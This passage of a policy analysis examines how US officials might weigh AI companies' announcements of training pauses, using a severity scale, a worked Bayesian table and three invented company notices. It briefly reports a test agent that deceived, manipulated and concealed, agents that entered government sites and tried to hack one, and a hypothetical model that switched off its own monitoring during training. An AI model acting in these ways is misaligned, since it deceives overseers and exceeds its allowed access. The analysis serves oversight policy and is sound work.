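| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across different uses |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, concealment or measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Controls have failed and corrective measures don't work |

The scale is hard to apply to the summer's incidents, and reasonable officials could place the same incident at opposite ends of it. For example, the agent that invented people in the AI Security Institute's test combined deception, manipulation and concealment, which suggests Level 4, but it did so in a test and caused no known harm, which suggests Level 1. IST published the scale in February, before any of these incidents, and took no position on the current level.

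Timing is also a problem. A developer that pauses because of a laboratory result will often be at Level 1, which IST labels "low", and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by Level 4 the systems may already be in use at scale. An agency that waits for a severe rating before supporting a halt may be too late, while one that acts on every laboratory result will be asking for halts constantly. The scale can't resolve this because it doesn't assign a response to each level. The October practices specify responses but have no levels, so an agency could combine the two by agreeing in advance, for example, that concealment during training means stopping the run and notifying the government.

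Such an agreement might have helped earlier. In Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), an unnamed veteran of counterterrorism and cyber defence writes that signs of danger are often visible, but nobody assembles them into a picture compelling enough to prompt action. The article appeared in August, the same month that former officials warned of AI agents unintentionally intruding into government systems. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that those warnings came before OpenAI's September disclosure.

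### When the company has something to gain

Some officials already suspect that companies' warnings are advertising or attempts to win rules that hurt smaller competitors. A company whose model is late or disappointing could also present the delay as caution.

Companies have also used national security to argue for the opposite policy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how OpenAI, Google and Amazon did this when the government asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. Amazon, for example, wrote that openness and technological dynamism best served the country's security. An official who has heard these arguments may well be sceptical when one company cites national security as a reason to stop.

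But companies can also hide dangers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that energy companies didn't fully share what they knew about climate change with policymakers or the public. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question whether AI companies would tell the government about evidence that their systems were dangerous. OpenAI did warn the agencies whose websites its agents had visited, as Condon reported, but one example doesn't settle the question. If officials dismiss every alarming announcement as marketing, companies will have less reason to make honest ones.

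To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is as serious as the company says. If it is, the company will announce it 80% of the time. If it isn't, a company that wants attention will make the same announcement 40% of the time. The announcement should then raise the official's estimate from 20% to about 33%.

| What the official learns | Estimate that the danger is serious |
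|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| The company announces a danger | 33% |
| The company announces a danger and gives up months of revenue | 67% |
| The company gives up revenue and a government test confirms the danger | 95% |
| The company gives up revenue but a government test finds nothing | 18% |

The third row assumes that a company would make such a sacrifice only 10% of the time if the danger weren't serious. The last two assume a test that detects a real danger 90% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time. A costly pause is therefore much more persuasive than a press release, but a good independent test can still overturn it. The test has to be independent because government staff who only reread the company's own logs may repeat its mistakes.

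The government can already run some of these tests. In May 2026, NIST (2026) announced agreements that support testing in classified environments, and said that developers frequently supplied models with reduced or no safeguards. Evaluators from across the government can take part, and a taskforce called TRAINS brings together experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. A biological or cyber finding would therefore reach people who understand it. CISA also has a playbook for AI companies to voluntarily share information about incidents with the government and other companies.

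Confirmation may have to stay private, though. In June the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models, according to *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (Miller, 2026). A secret result could still persuade the NSA, but it would be much less help to a developer trying to convince investors, competitors or most members of Congress that its pause was justified.

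Private evaluators can publish, but some officials may not trust them either. Johnson reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of hiring established security firms. The October guidance encourages companies to use independent outside auditors. It also warns them against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems, which METR's president told Congress had become almost universal at frontier companies.

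Even a fully confirmed finding may not lead governments to support a pause. If a competitor finds the same hacking ability in its own model, the first company's claim is more believable, but its halt does less to prevent attacks because attackers could try the competitor's model.

### Three imagined notices

OpenAI has said it expects to pause again, so officials will probably have to read more announcements like these. All three and the reactions to them are invented.

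> We have postponed publishing our new model's weights by 60 days. In a laboratory exercise with harmless materials, beginners who used the model succeeded three times as often as beginners with only the internet. CAISI has checked the data. Approved biodefence laboratories will keep their access.

Biodefence offices would probably read this finding as a threat. The model mainly helps beginners, and the government keeps the defensive uses. Delaying the release also matters, because the company can't recall the weights once they are public. Officials would still ask how many beginners took part in the study and whether another downloadable model gives the same help. If one does, the delay achieves little. They might also decide that the company should never publish the weights, in which case they would welcome the delay and object to ending it.

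> We are suspending all training for six months. Our latest model scored below our internal standard for alignment, and many of our staff have serious ethical concerns about the direction of this technology. We urge the rest of the industry to join us.

Here the company names no attacker, no incident and no harm to the country. Nobody outside the company can check the score, and competitors are free to continue. Six months is also about the length of the entire American lead, by Sacks's lower estimate. The White House would almost certainly see a lost advantage, and the appeal to the industry would strengthen any suspicion that the company wanted to slow its competitors.

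The facts behind this notice might be more serious than the wording suggests. Suppose the score was low because the model had repeatedly switched off its monitoring during training. That would fit the agencies' definition of a control incident, and their guidance would favour stopping the activity. A company in this position should report what the model did, supply the logs and say what has to change before training resumes. It should not report an ordinary bad score as an incident, since officials who found out would have good reason to doubt its next warning.

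> Our new model broke into a hardened test network in every attempt. We have paused training of its successor for three months. Nobody outside the company, including government customers, will have access to the model until we have better safeguards.

Agencies would disagree about this finding. CISA would welcome the extra time for hospitals and power companies to patch their systems, but it would also want the model's help in finding the flaws. If the company let NSA testers in, the agency could confirm the result, but it would then have to explain to its own hackers why they couldn't use the model. The Defense Department would ask whether another supplier had a similar model.

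The last sentence of the notice would cause most of the resentment. If the company gave government testers and selected defenders access, the NSA and CISA would have much less to object to, though they would still disagree about the training halt.
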